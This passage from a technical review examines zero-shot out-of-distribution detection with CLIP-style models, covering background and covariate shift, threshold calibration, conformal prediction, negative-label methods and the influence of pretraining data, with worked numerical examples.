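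The argument therefore guarantees that ZOC's AUROC on SUN397 will be 82% in both conditions only if the target stays fixed. The new mix happened to make little difference. AUROC fell from 86% to 85% for mountains, rose from 77% to 78% for forests, and stayed at 84% for water.

The share of unknown images also changed slightly, which affects another of the paper's measures, AUPRC. This is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it averages precision over many thresholds. Precision is the share of rejected images that really are unknown. Suppose a detector rejects 80% of unknown images and 2% of known ones. If 5% of the target is unknown, its precision is

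$$\frac{0.05\times 0.80}{0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.02} \approx 68\%$$

If 7% is unknown, precision rises to 75%, even though the same detector separates the two groups equally well. On CIFAR-100, the unknown share was 5% without background shift and averaged 7% with it. ZOC's AUPRC was 69% without the shift and 74% with it, about the difference that the change in proportions would produce. On SUN397, the difference was only one point, 22% against 23%.

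These results are consistent with the argument, but the label-noise test is the clearer demonstration because it keeps the test images fixed. The SUN397 test also shows that "insensitive to background shift" is too broad. A zero-shot detector is insensitive to the shift only when it comes from a change in the source rather than the target.

### An unchanged score can still be poor

Under background shift on SUN397, ZOC scored 82%, higher than ARPL, PULSE and uPU with ResNet-50. CoLOR, which learns from both source and target images, scored 98% with the same encoder, even though the shift lowered its score by 2 points and left ZOC's unchanged.

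The gap is larger on AUPRC, where CoLOR scored 91% and ZOC 23%. A random ranking would get about 7%, the share of unknown images in the target. When so few images are unknown, flagging even a modest fraction of the known ones produces more false alarms than true detections.

Seeing the unlabelled target explains only part of CoLOR's advantage, because CAC uses no target images during training and still reached 98% under background shift with CLIP-L/14. Some of its lead over ZOC must come from the larger encoder, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

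The choice of unknown classes also suited detectors that learn from images. Chaudhari and colleagues wanted unknown classes that were clearly separable from the known ones, and checked this by training a separate classifier with the true labels of both, treating an AUROC above 98% as ideal. ZOC's errors on SUN397 are therefore probably not due to shops and mountains looking alike. One possible cause is the words ZOC generates. For a photograph of a bakery, "bread" may fit better than a broad class name such as "shopping", which would lead ZOC to reject a known image, as it did with the espresso.

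On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with ZOC at 95% and CoLOR at 77% under background shift. But in that comparison CoLOR used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on small images, while ZOC benefited from CLIP's pretraining. Neither dataset allows a fair ranking of the two approaches.

### Changing the target images instead

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the source fixed and changing the target. They kept the same OOD images but added three sets showing ImageNet classes to the ordinary ImageNet test images: corrupted images (ImageNet-C), images in other styles (ImageNet-R), and new photographs that are harder to classify (ImageNet-V2).

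Each cell gives the result on the ordinary test images, then with the covariate-shifted images added.

| Measure (%) | ResNet-18 | Linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 69.23 → 48.77 | 74.61 → 61.94 | 67.01 → 59.22 |
| AUROC, near OOD (NINCO) | 77.66 → 63.91 | 76.92 → 60.40 | 75.06 → 66.17 |
| AUROC, far OOD (iNaturalist) | 87.06 → 76.25 | 89.07 → 74.91 | 88.54 → 81.90 |

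Zero-shot CLIP now loses almost 9 points of near-OOD AUROC. Its score depends on the image x, so changing the images can change the scores. For example, a sketch of a dog may match "a photo of a dog" less distinctly than a photograph does, which lowers its score towards those of the OOD images.

The averages understate the effect on the added images because the known set still includes the ordinary test images. If half of the known set were added images, for example, the near-OOD AUROC for those images alone would have to be about 57% to lower the average from 75.06% to 66.17%.

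Zero-shot CLIP lost less than the other two classifiers on every measure. On near OOD, it started slightly behind both and finished ahead of them. The argument about source data can't explain this, because it doesn't cover changes in the target. A more likely reason is that CLIP's pretraining data contain drawings, blurred pictures and many other styles alongside ordinary photographs. The linear probe only partly supports this explanation, because it uses the same image encoder yet lost more than 16 points of near-OOD AUROC. Fitting the last layer to ordinary ImageNet photographs seems to have removed some of the robustness that zero-shot CLIP keeps by using class names.

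Zero-shot CLIP's advantage over the trained classifiers therefore depends on the target. It performed better on these styles and corruptions, but the result could differ on satellite or texture images, which are further from CLIP's pretraining data.

### An impossibility result and what pretraining adds

Chaudhari and colleagues prove a lemma that seems to rule out success under background shift. For any algorithm that receives labelled source images and unlabelled target images, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 50%, even though a perfect detector for that task exists.

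The proof uses a world with only four possible images, A to D, and two known classes. The number ε is small.

| Image | Share of source class 1 | Share of source class 2 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 − ε | 0 |
| C | 0 | ε | 1/2 |
| D | ε | 0 | 1/2 |

In one version of the task, the target's C images belong to known classes and its D images are unknown. In the other, the reverse is true. Both versions have the same source data and unlabelled target data, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. If its error rate is δ in the first version, it is 1 − δ in the second, so at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more.

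The example also satisfies a condition called strong positivity, which earlier work used to guarantee success when only the proportions of the known classes change. The condition holds here because images A and B never show the unknown class and each belongs to just one known class. The lemma shows that strong positivity is not enough once the appearance of the known classes can also change.

In the lemma, the known classes are only numbers, but a zero-shot detector receives their names, which pretraining has linked to images. Suppose class 1 is "workplace" and class 2 is "shop". Image A is an office, B a bakery, C a market stall and D a waterfall, which appears in a few source photographs labeled "workplace" because a park ranger is standing in front of it. CLIP would probably match the market stall to "shop" much better than the waterfall to either name. It would then accept C and reject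 D, which is correct in the first version of the task.

The lemma still holds. If the second version uses the same two names, the detector gives the same answers and gets everything wrong. The detector has an advantage because the second version is an unlikely task. Few people who list "shop" and "workplace" want a detector to accept waterfalls and reject market stalls. The source and target samples contain no information about which version is more likely, but captions on the web do, because they record how people normally use the words. If the two versions used different names, the detector would receive different inputs, and the proof's claim that nothing distinguishes the versions would no longer hold.

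CoLOR relies on comparing target images with source images. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the unknown class is separable from the known ones and that every kind of known image in the target also occurs in the source. The four-image example violates the first assumption because the unknown image, whether C or D, also appears in the source. When both assumptions hold, a target image unlike anything in the source must be unknown, regardless of the class names.

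The two approaches therefore fail on different tasks. If a park service counts waterfalls as workplaces, its source photographs can teach CoLOR this unusual meaning, while a zero-shot detector given only the word "workplace" will probably reject the waterfalls. But if the target contains market stalls and the source has none, CoLOR may treat the stalls as a new class, while CLIP may recognise them from the word "shop" alone.

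## How source data can still affect the decision

Changing the source images doesn't change how a zero-shot detector ranks images, but it can change which images the detector accepts. Users usually set the threshold γ so that 95% of a set of known-class images pass. If that set comes from the source data, replacing it moves the threshold, and the detector may then reject an image it used to accept.

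### A threshold set on studio photographs

Suppose a furniture shop has studio photographs of its products and wants to recognise the same products in customers' photographs. The scores follow normal distributions, with invented numbers:

| Images | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Studio photographs of the products (source) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Customers' photographs of the products (target, known) | 0.84 | 0.08 |
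| Customers' photographs of other things (target, OOD) | 0.65 | 0.08 |

The studio photographs have no effect on AUROC, which depends only on the two target rows:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.84-0.65}{\sqrt{0.08^2+0.08^2}}\right)\approx 95\%$$

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The studio photographs therefore give a threshold of 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.82. The next table compares this threshold with those from two other sources. The second is a set of dark, blurred photographs with a mean score of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

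| Images used to set the threshold | γ | Known target images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio photographs | 0.82 | 61% | 2% |
| Photographs like the customers' | 0.71 | 95% | 23% |
| Dark, blurred photographs | 0.65 | 99% | 51% |

The detector accepts only 61% of the shop's products instead of the 95% the shop asked for. If a tenth of the customers' photographs are OOD, then out of every 1,000 photographs the detector rejects about 350 of known products and 98 that are OOD. The blurred photographs cause the opposite error, making the detector accept half of the OOD images. The decisions are invariant to source-data shift only if γ stays fixed or is set using something other than the source data.

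### Why FPR95 hides the problem

Researchers compute FPR95 with a threshold set on the known images in the test set, so in the example FPR95 is 23% whichever source photographs the shop has. But the shop can't use that threshold unless someone first identifies known products among the customers' photographs.

Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024) object in *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* that most work on OOD detection uses this approach to avoid choosing a threshold. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) had already described threshold selection as a problem that the literature seldom addressed. It suggested setting the threshold by treating in-distribution images that the classifier mislabels as stand-ins for OOD images. In every test, the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one. But finding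 mislabelled images requires labels, so this threshold still depends on the source data.

Even a threshold that accepts exactly 95% of known images may let through most OOD images. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) cite false positive rates of 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark at this setting.

### Changing only the calibration images

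Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested a case similar to the studio-photo example on real images. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible class names for each image instead of one. It uses labelled calibration images to set a threshold so that the set contains the true name at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. This guarantee requires the calibration and target images to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same distribution.

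The models were CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, with their weights frozen. APS, one way to build the set of names, adds names from the most probable down for as long as their total probability stays within the threshold. The table shows how often the set contained the true name, against a target of 90%, when the threshold came from a different image dataset.

| Target images | Calibrated on ordinary ImageNet | Calibrated on ImageNet-V2 | Calibrated on ImageNet-Sketch |
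|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | – | 91–93% | 93% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 87–89% | – | 91–92% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 86% | 88% | – |

Each row uses the same target images, names and models, so the differences within it come only from the calibration images. Harder calibration images gave looser thresholds, as the blurred photographs did for the shop.

These differences are small, but APS was the most stable of the three methods tested. A simpler method, LAC, includes every name whose softmax probability is above a cutoff. Its set is empty exactly when MCM would reject the image, because the largest probability is below the cutoff. With a cutoff from ordinary ImageNet photographs, LAC included the true name for 77% to 84% of the drawings. It included the true name for only 29% to 45% of ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers get them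 wrong. Trained classifiers have the same problem. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that thresholds from ordinary ImageNet images missed the target rate on every shifted dataset.

The results also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On the drawings, APS included the true name 86% of the time overall, but less than 70% of the time for 10% to 12% of the classes, and never for the worst class. The classes that did badly on drawings were mostly different from those that did badly on ordinary photographs (the correlations were below 0.2), so checking the source data for weak classes would have missed most of them.

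Differences between classes also make a threshold sensitive to class proportions. Suppose a threshold accepts 99% of chairs and 91% of lamps. It accepts the intended 95% of source images if the source has equal numbers of each, but only about 92% of known target images if 90% of them are lamps. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports this effect in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The share of known images wrongly rejected varied more as the class proportions moved further from those used to set the threshold.

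Unlabelled target images can restore the average. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) introduced Conf-OT, which adjusts the calibration and target scores together. In Sharma and Dutta's tests, it brought the average on drawings back to 89–90%, but the worst class stayed at zero. Setting a separate threshold for each class using labelled drawings raised CLIP's worst class to 75%. With 15 labelled drawings per class, or 15,000 in all, the worst class reached only about 53%.

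### Choosing a threshold without source images

The simplest option is to borrow a threshold from another dataset. Bendou and colleagues study detectors with a single known class, which accept an image if its cosine similarity to the class name is high enough. They chose the threshold that worked best on average over 1,000 such tasks from ImageNet, then used it on other datasets. It worked well on some but was far from the best threshold for others. Broad names such as "plants" have lower cosine similarity to their images than narrow names such as the name of a single species, so a threshold that works for one kind of name can be wrong for the other.

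They therefore let the threshold vary with the image. A language model suggests ten things that people might confuse with the known class, and the detector averages their text embeddings into one vector n. It accepts image v as class t if

$$\cos(v,t)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\cos(v,n)+\tfrac12\,\bar\gamma$$

where γ̄ is the threshold from ImageNet. They measured the results by macro F1, which balances wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. The ImageNet threshold alone scored 78.8%, the negative names alone 66.2%, and the combination 79.6%. Most of the performance therefore came from a number fitted to labelled ImageNet images. It doesn't depend on the user's own source data, but it isn't free of labelled images either.

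CLIPN's built-in decision rule, which needs no separate threshold, scored 62.7% in the same comparison. Combining it with the ImageNet threshold raised the score to 76.7%. A rule without an adjustable threshold still has a fixed boundary between accepting and rejecting that can be in the wrong place.

Another approach uses the unlabelled target images. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, keep a queue of recent MCM scores. They expect the scores to form two peaks, one for known images and one for OOD images, and choose the threshold that makes the scores on each side as similar to one another as possible:

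$$\min_{\gamma}\ \Big[\operatorname{Var}\{S_i: S_i>\gamma\}+\operatorname{Var}\{S_i: S_i\le\gamma\}\Big]$$

If half of the customers' photographs were OOD, this rule would put the shop's threshold midway between the two means, at about 0.745. The detector would then accept 88% of known images and 12% of OOD images, whatever the studio photographs looked like. But if every photograph showed a known product, the scores would form only one peak, and the rule would put the threshold in the middle of it and reject half of the photographs. Cao and colleagues had a similar problem with a small detector that they trained during use, and they dealt with it by mixing random-noise images into the stream.

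With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, MCM with this threshold rejected 98% of house-number photographs but only 76% of Places scenes. It accepted and correctly named 82% to 84% of the known images. *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with a different score. Its ImageNet results varied greatly with the value of a fixed threshold, and the adaptive threshold nearly matched the best fixed value found by searching. However, an adaptive threshold makes each decision depend on which images came before it.

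Where OOD images are dangerous, users can instead limit the share of them that the detector accepts. Vishwakarma and colleagues look for the lowest threshold that accepts no more than, say, 5% of OOD images. For the shop, this threshold is about 0.78 and accepts 77% of the known products. The ideal threshold depends only on the OOD images, so changing the source images or the known target images doesn't affect it.

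Finding it takes human labels:

1. At first, people check every image.
2. Later, they check every image the detector rejects and a small random sample of those it accepts.
3. After each new label, the system estimates the share of OOD images accepted at each possible threshold and adds a margin for uncertainty.
4. It uses the lowest threshold for which this total is within the limit.

Halving the permitted share roughly quadruples the bound on how long step 1 can last. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of OOD images does not change. *ASAT* (2025) makes the same assumption and leaves covariate shift for future work. It updates the scoring function as well as the threshold, so human labels can also change the ranking.

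### Settings chosen with source images

Most zero-shot detectors have settings besides the threshold, and a user may choose them by testing on source images. Unlike the threshold, these settings can change the ranking, so AUROC may then depend on the source data too.

| Choice | How source images can influence it | Can it change the ranking? | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Set to accept 95% of them | No | The value of γ |
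| Temperature | Fitted to their labels | Yes | The value of τ |
| Prompt templates | Chosen for accuracy on them | Yes | The exact wording |
| Negative labels | Number chosen by testing on them | Yes | The full list |
| Backbone (the pretrained model) | Chosen for its results on them | Yes | The model's weights |
| Class names | Rewritten after looking at them | Yes | The exact names |

Changing the temperature can reverse how two images rank. Suppose image A has cosines of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 with three class names, and image B has 0.27, 0.20 and 0.20. At a temperature of 1, A ranks higher, with an MCM score of 0.356 against B's 0.349. At 0.01, B ranks higher, with 0.998 against 0.73, because A's two close matches split the probability. The choice of temperature matters less at high values, since Ming and colleagues found similar performance anywhere between 0.5 and 100.

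Prompt templates often reflect a particular dataset. Radford and colleagues wrote CLIP's 80 templates around the kinds of images in ImageNet. Even on ImageNet, Ming and colleagues got slightly better OOD detection from five simple templates of their own than from those 80, so templates written for a source dataset are not necessarily the best for rejecting OOD images.

The number of negative labels can matter more. Zhu and colleagues keep the 500 most useful labels for ImageNet and 100 for narrower tasks such as bird species. They measure performance by the harmonic mean of accuracy on known images and the share of OOD images rejected. With ImageNet images as known and SUN scenes as OOD, using 1,000 labels instead of 500 lowered the mean from 78.0% to 71.3%.

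Which backbone performs best also depends on the images used to compare them. Using MCM with ImageNet, Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 30.9% for CLIP-B/16 and 44.5% for a ResNet version of CLIP on iNaturalist. On SUN, the ResNet was slightly better, at 35.1% against 37.6%.

Many default settings come from experiments on ImageNet, which Bendou and colleagues describe as a common dataset for choosing them. A "zero-shot" result on ImageNet may therefore have benefited from labelled ImageNet images. The invariance still holds for a user who keeps the defaults, because replacing the user's own source images can't change them.

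### Names written to fit the source

Source data can most easily influence the score unnoticed through the class names. Suppose a user looks through the source images for "workplace", sees mostly offices and renames the class "office". The detector still uses no source images, but photographs of factories will probably match the new name less well. With a different source, the user might have chosen "factory". The invariance holds only if the user writes the names before looking at the source, or keeps them unchanged when the source changes.

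Two correct names for the same class can give different scores. iNaturalist labels species by their scientific names, but CLIP learned mostly from captions with common names. Bendou and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to translate the labels into common names before testing any detector.

Adding names can change the ranking, as negative labels do, and can also make an old threshold useless. For 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues' threshold at a temperature of 1 was about 0.011. If the user extends the list to 1,000 names, the average probability per name drops to 0.001. Ming and colleagues observed that CLIP's cosines nearly always lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the highest possible score would be about 0.0012. The detector would then reject every image until the user set a new threshold.

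## Why performance depends on how close the target is to the pretraining data

A zero-shot detector compares an image with names, so its score depends on how well pretraining connected that kind of image with those words. CLIP learned the connection from captioned web images, so the connection is strong for dogs and cars, which people often photograph and caption, and weaker for satellite images, surface textures and medical scans. The same detector can therefore do well on one target and badly on another.

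### What contrastive training doesn't teach

The training objective helps to explain why rare kinds of image cause trouble. Take the half of CLIP's loss that matches image i to the captions in its batch, L_i = −log p_ii, where p_ij is the probability that the model matches image i to caption j. If we ignore the rescaling of vectors to length one, its gradient with respect to the image embedding is

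$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial v_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{j}p_{ij}\,t_j-t_i\Big)$$

A training step moves v_i in the opposite direction. This brings the image closer to its own caption t_i and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch, especially those the model confuses with t_i.

The sum covers only captions in the same batch, so the model is directly trained to distinguish two satellite images only when both are in one batch. Suppose one pair in 100 shows a dog and one in 100,000 is a satellite image (both frequencies are invented). A batch of 32,768 pairs then contains about 328 dog pictures, which form about 54,000 pairs with each other. It contains 0.33 satellite images on average, and only about 4% of batches contain two or more. Satellite images are 1,000 times rarer than dog pictures, so pairs of satellite images within a batch are about a million times rarer than pairs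 of dog pictures.

The captions also have to use words for the target classes. If people usually caption satellite images with the name of a place, the model learns to connect the images with places rather than with types of land such as "orchard". It can still learn something indirectly, because a bridge seen from above shares some features with a bridge seen from the side, but training doesn't guarantee that this will be enough.

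### Four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images

Either the known images or the OOD images can be unfamiliar to CLIP, with different effects. The table uses invented cosine similarities to compare two lists of known names. At a temperature of 1, MCM ranks images by how much the best match exceeds the average (fourth column). A detector with negative labels at a temperature of 0.01 ranks them roughly by the last column.

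| Known names | Image | Cosines with the known names | Best minus average | Best minus closest negative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, car | Dog (known) | 0.28, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| dog, cat, car | Boat (OOD, familiar) | 0.27, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.007 | −0.03 |
| dog, cat, car | Cell under an electron microscope (OOD, unfamiliar) | 0.17, 0.17, 0.15 | 0.007 | −0.01 |
| runway, harbour, orchard | Runway from above (known) | 0.23, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.013 | −0.01 |
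| runway, harbour, orchard | Dog (OOD, familiar) | 0.15, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.003 | −0.14 |
| runway, harbour, orchard | Quarry from above (OOD, unfamiliar) | 0.21, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.010 | −0.01 |

Suppose these differences vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the average difference is d higher for known images than for OOD images, the AUROC is Φ(d/0.014).

When both groups are common in CLIP's pretraining data, as dogs and boats are, either method separates them almost perfectly. A dog image clearly matches one label, and a boat image matches a negative label better than any in-distribution label.

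When only the OOD images are unfamiliar, detection can still work well because the in-distribution dogs still score high. But an unfamiliar image's embedding can fall anywhere in the space, including close to that of an in-distribution class name. This may happen with textures, which CLIP classifies poorly and which were the hardest of the four usual OOD sets for MCM on ImageNet.

When only the images of known classes are far from the pretraining data, MCM's AUROC drops to 76%, because an aerial image of a runway matches "runway" only slightly better than the other class names. Negative labels solve this problem almost completely, because an image from outside the known classes, such as a dog, matches one of them very well, while the runway doesn't match any of them well.

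When both groups are unfamiliar, MCM gets 59% and the detector with negative labels gets 50%. The runway and the quarry are equally close to dictionary words unrelated to the difference between them.

### Satellite images and textures

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the last two combinations on real images. They used PatternNet, which contains satellite images of 38 types of land and landmark, and Describable Textures, which contains 47 kinds of texture. About half of the classes in each dataset were known (19 and 23), and images of the rest served as near OOD. The far-OOD images included handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and scenes.

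The next table compares a fine-tuned ResNet-18 with zero-shot CLIP-B/16. Both use the maximum softmax probability as the score. The table also includes ImageNet and CIFAR-100 for comparison, with the same near-OOD sets as before.

| Known classes | Accuracy, ResNet-18 (%) | Accuracy, CLIP (%) | Near-OOD AUROC, ResNet-18 (%) | Near-OOD AUROC, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.23 | 67.01 | 77.66 | 75.06 |
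| CIFAR-100 | 83.30 | 66.50 | 83.16 | 73.99 |
| Textures | 79.46 | 55.76 | 71.53 | 59.63 |
| Satellite images | 99.78 | 70.12 | 94.91 | 72.50 |

CLIP is more accurate on satellite images than on ImageNet, but it chooses from 19 class names instead of 1,000. Comparing CLIP with the trained classifier is more informative, because both classify the same images into the same classes. CLIP's accuracy trails the classifier's by 2 points on ImageNet, 17 on CIFAR-100, 24 on textures and 30 on satellite images. Its near-OOD AUROC trails by 3, 9, 12 and 22 points, respectively. Both gaps grow in the same order, though four datasets are too few to establish a rule.

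On satellite images, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.59% and a near-OOD AUROC of 96.32% for a linear probe trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The image embeddings therefore contain the information needed to tell the land types apart, but the text embeddings of the class names are poorly aligned with them. The probe differs from zero-shot CLIP only in learning its class weights from labelled images instead of taking them from the class names, so the comparison supports the conclusion that the name embeddings cause zero-shot CLIP's weaker results. It doesn't show that a shortage of satellite images in the pretraining data caused the poor alignment.

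The texture results are harder to interpret. Even the probe gets only 83.70% accuracy and 80.74% AUROC, and ResNet-18 does worse at detection. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the task itself. For example, a surface can be both bumpy and pitted, but the dataset gives it one main label.

A larger model can compensate for some of the shift. MCM's near-OOD AUROC on satellite images was 66.26% with CLIP-B/32, 71.85% with CLIP-B/16 and 81.29% with CLIP-L/14. OpenAI pretrained all three models on the same data, so the pretraining data alone doesn't determine performance. On textures the larger model made little difference, with AUROCs of 63.19%, 61.84% and 65.87% in the same order.

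Humblot-Renaux and colleagues define zero-shot shift as a large distance between the target and CLIP's training distribution, but they don't measure that distance. They treat satellite and texture images as examples of this shift because CLIP classifies them poorly. If low accuracy is the only sign that a target is far from the pretraining data, distance can't independently explain the low accuracy.

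### Negative labels under two kinds of shift

The same tests compared MCM with NegLabel, which adds 10,000 dictionary words to the known class names. The table gives AUROC in per cent with CLIP-B/16. The near-OOD figures differ slightly from those above because they are averages where a benchmark has several near-OOD sets, and because MCM uses a temperature of 1 here.

| Known classes | Near OOD, MCM | Near OOD, NegLabel | Far OOD, MCM | Far OOD, NegLabel |
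|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.90 | 73.15 | 91.33 | 94.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.63 | 70.10 | 79.10 | 66.77 |
| Textures | 61.84 | 55.03 | 86.91 | 90.67 |
| Satellite images | 71.85 | 65.85 | 86.81 | 98.49 |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' conclusion that generating OOD prompts brings no gain under zero-shot shift holds for near OOD, but not for all far OOD. On near OOD, NegLabel did worse than MCM on both satellite images and textures with all three encoders. On far OOD, negative labels raised AUROC by almost 12 points when satellite images were the known classes, but for textures they helped only with CLIP-B/16. The satellite results match the invented example, where negative labels helped to reject the dog but not the quarry.

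NegLabel also did worse than MCM on CIFAR-100, whose classes are mostly everyday animals and objects. The images are tiny, which may make them unfamiliar in a different way, but the result means that a drop in performance from negative labels does not by itself indicate a specialised domain.

Jiang and colleagues judged NegLabel much more favourably. They replaced the ordinary ImageNet test images with four shifted versions: new photographs (ImageNet-V2), drawings (ImageNet-Sketch), other styles (ImageNet-R) and hard photographs (ImageNet-A). The figures are averages over the four usual OOD sets.

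| Known images | AUROC, MCM (%) | AUROC, NegLabel (%) | FPR95, MCM (%) | FPR95, NegLabel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 90.82 | 94.21 | 43.93 | 25.40 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.43 | 93.08 | 55.61 | 29.77 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 82.26 | 93.59 | 70.13 | 27.42 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.68 | 94.54 | 76.72 | 20.63 |
| ImageNet-A | 72.16 | 87.94 | 80.88 | 43.23 |

MCM gets much worse on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, where it declines less. NegLabel barely changes on drawings and improves on ImageNet-R. It does badly only on ImageNet-A, where its FPR95 varies widely around the average, from 4.09% for iNaturalist to 64.34% for textures.

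Jiang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the way NegLabel adds up the probabilities of all the known names. Suppose the known names are "husky", "malamute" and "teapot". A photo of a husky has cosines of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.17 with them, and a drawing of one has 0.26, 0.26 and 0.17. For MCM, the lead of the best match over the average falls from 0.057 to 0.030, because the drawing could be either breed. NegLabel counts the probabilities of both breeds, so confusing them barely lowers its score, which is still above 0.999 if the closest negative label has a cosine of 0.18 with the drawing.

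The two sets of results are consistent because the detectors had to separate different things. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the known images were drawings or other versions of ImageNet classes, while the OOD images were the usual plants, scenes and textures. "Husky" is a common word, and the web contains plenty of drawings of dogs. A photo of a flower will also match a flower name from the dictionary far better than a drawing of a husky does. In the near-OOD satellite test, both the known and OOD images were taken by satellite, so a negative label that matched one group would tend to match the other too.

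NegLabel selects words far from the known names, which may add to the problem. If the known names describe textures, this rule tends to discard words for other textures, which are the words that would match the near-OOD images. In the simplified model of NegLabel, this makes p₁, the chance that a negative label matches a known image, almost equal to p₂, the chance that it matches an OOD image. ImageNet's 1,000 names cover so many subjects that the rule can still keep useful words. Many of the near-OOD classes in the ImageNet benchmark also have names in WordNet.

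This explanation fits the numbers, but neither paper tests it directly. A direct test would use drawings of half the ImageNet classes as known and drawings of the other half as OOD. If NegLabel still beat MCM, unfamiliar style alone would not explain NegLabel's failure on satellite images.

### Comparing CLIP models from different sources

The experiments so far change the target and keep the model fixed. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) instead keeps ImageNet as the known data and compares 51 zero-shot CLIP models, using MCM as the score. The models differ in architecture and size, and were pretrained on either LAION or WIT, the 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI collected for CLIP.

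Among models from the same source, those that classified ImageNet more accurately were also better at rejecting OOD images on all five OOD sets tested. The relationship was weaker for ordinary ImageNet classifiers and unclear for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it isn't a general property of good classifiers.

Models pretrained on WIT and those pretrained on LAION followed different trends. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the WIT models were better at detection on three of the five OOD sets. Tu and colleagues found that the source of the pretraining data affected detection more than the amount did, even though the LAION subsets ranged from 80 million to 2 billion pairs.

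A larger version of the study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), included 84 zero-shot models, some of them much less accurate, and found the same two patterns on NINCO. The NINCO result matters because mislabelled images in the older OOD sets could have contributed to the original result. Tu and colleagues also report that filtering the pretraining data improved both accuracy and OOD detection for CLIP models with transformer image encoders.

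These results are mostly correlational. A larger encoder can raise accuracy and AUROC together without either causing the other. The WIT and LAION models also differ in who trained them and how, so the data may not fully explain why their trends differ. The study shows that two models with equal accuracy on the known classes can differ in how well they reject inputs from other classes, but it doesn't measure how close a target is to the pretraining data, since the known classes are always those of ImageNet.

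Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to detection when something other than the model changes. Tu and colleagues tested five WIT models and found that using fewer prompt templates generally lowered accuracy, but on SUN, detection was better with five templates than with 80. A user comparing CLIP models from one source can reasonably start with the most accurate one, but accuracy alone isn't enough to choose the prompts.

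### Concept frequency and similarity to the test images

Open pretraining datasets such as LAION allow a more direct test, because researchers can count what is in them. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found, across 34 models and five pretraining datasets, that performance on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency in the pretraining data. If ten times as many examples add 8 points of accuracy, for instance, a hundred times as many add 16. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for similarity between pretraining and test images.

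Rare concepts may also look more alike or have more ambiguous names than common ones, so the counts alone don't prove that adding examples would raise accuracy by the same amount. The study measures how well models recognise, retrieve or generate a concept, not how well they reject images that belong to none of the listed classes.

CLIP may instead do well on familiar benchmarks because its pretraining data contains nearly the same images. Radford and colleagues searched that data for duplicates of the images in 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. However, a search for duplicates can miss images that are very similar but not duplicates.

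In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the LAION images most similar to the test images, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. They then trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall. Because the researchers changed the training data directly, this is causal evidence that very similar images explain only part of CLIP's accuracy.

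*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed whole styles from the pretraining data, rather than only close matches to the test images. It trained CLIP on one subset of LAION with only natural images and another with only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The results showed that a significant part of CLIP's performance on a style comes from having seen that style in pretraining. The two experiments are consistent if CLIP needs many drawings to recognise drawings, but not near-copies of the drawings in the test.

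Both experiments concern classification, so applying them to OOD detection relies on the correlation between accuracy and detection that Tu and colleagues found. A causal test of detection would be to train two CLIP models on the same data, except that one dataset omits satellite images, and compare their AUROCs for distinguishing known from held-out land types.

### An apparent counterexample

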